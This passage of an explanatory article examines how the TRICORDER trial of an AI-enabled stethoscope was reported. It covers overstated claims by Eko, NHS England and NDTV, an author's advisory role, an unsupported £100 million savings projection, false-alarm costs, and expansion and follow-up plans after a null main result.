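Others still led with the more favourable numbers. Eko Health's *The Lancet Publishes TRICORDER Study* (2026), released the day after the paper, gives the three matched ratios in its first paragraph and does not mention that diagnoses did not rise in the practices with the device. NHS England's *Sickness to prevention* describes the device as "2.33 times more effective in diagnosing heart failure" when used as intended. That is wrong even if the matching was perfect, because the ratio compares rates of diagnosis, not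 the accuracy of two tests. NHS England also writes that Imperial's researchers developed the stethoscope, which Eko makes.

NDTV's *AI-Enabled Stethoscopes May Boost Diagnosis Of Heart Diseases* also wrongly names Sergio Cinza-Sanjurjo, of Santiago de Compostela University in Spain, as the corresponding author. Imperial led the trial. Cinza-Sanjurjo may have written a comment that accompanied the paper, since NDTV quotes him on the difficulty of fitting AI into busy practices.

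Nicholas Peters, the trial's senior author, declares in the draft protocol that he is an adviser to Eko Health, the device's manufacturer. The other authors declare no competing interests. Eko's press release quotes Peters as saying that the findings "underscore" the technology's clinical importance and real-world impact. An adviser's enthusiasm is a reason for caution about how he interprets the matched figures, although the unfavourable main result makes it hard to argue that the researchers designed the trial to flatter the device.

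### Savings that depended on earlier diagnosis

The British government's National Institute for Health and Care Research gave the project about £1.2 million. O'Hare reports that the researchers hoped to save the NHS £2,400 per patient by avoiding emergency visits. NHS Digital's *TRICORDER case study*, last edited in August 2024, projects that using the device nationwide would save £100 million.

NHS Digital projected savings of £100 million before there were any results. At £2,400 saved per patient, that would require about 42,000 patients to avoid an emergency diagnosis. Britain has just over 8,000 practices, so this is about five patients per practice. The trial found no significant shift from hospital to community diagnosis, which leaves the projection unsupported.

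The projection also omits the cost of false alarms. If two of every three flags are wrong, the NHS pays for blood tests and perhaps scans for two people without heart failure for every one who has it. The researchers planned to compare costs, test use and prescriptions between the two groups of practices, but the published summaries include no cost results.

### Wider use without a new trial result

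Despite the main result, more practices are to receive the device. In September 2025, Diagnostics World reported plans to expand its use in South London, Sussex and Wales. Eko said in a January 2026 announcement that the trial's findings "have informed expanded use" in the same three areas. The announcement does not include the number of practices or how they will avoid the fall in use seen during the trial.

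Dougherty suggests connecting the device to electronic health records and using it on higher-risk patients. Connecting it would remove some of the extra work. Choosing higher-risk patients would reduce the share of false alarms, but GPs already suspect heart disease in many of them and should be ordering the blood test anyway. The device would be most useful for patients whose symptoms a GP has not yet linked to the heart.

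Imperial planned another randomised study, of a targeted screening programme for heart failure. According to the Health Research Authority's summary, *TRICORDER-PLUS*, Imperial would donate stethoscopes to GP practices. There were too few for every interested practice, so each would have a 50% chance of receiving one. A London research ethics committee gave the proposal an unfavourable opinion on April 9, 2025. Researchers can revise a proposal and apply again after such a decision, but the summary does not include the committee's reasons or any later approval.
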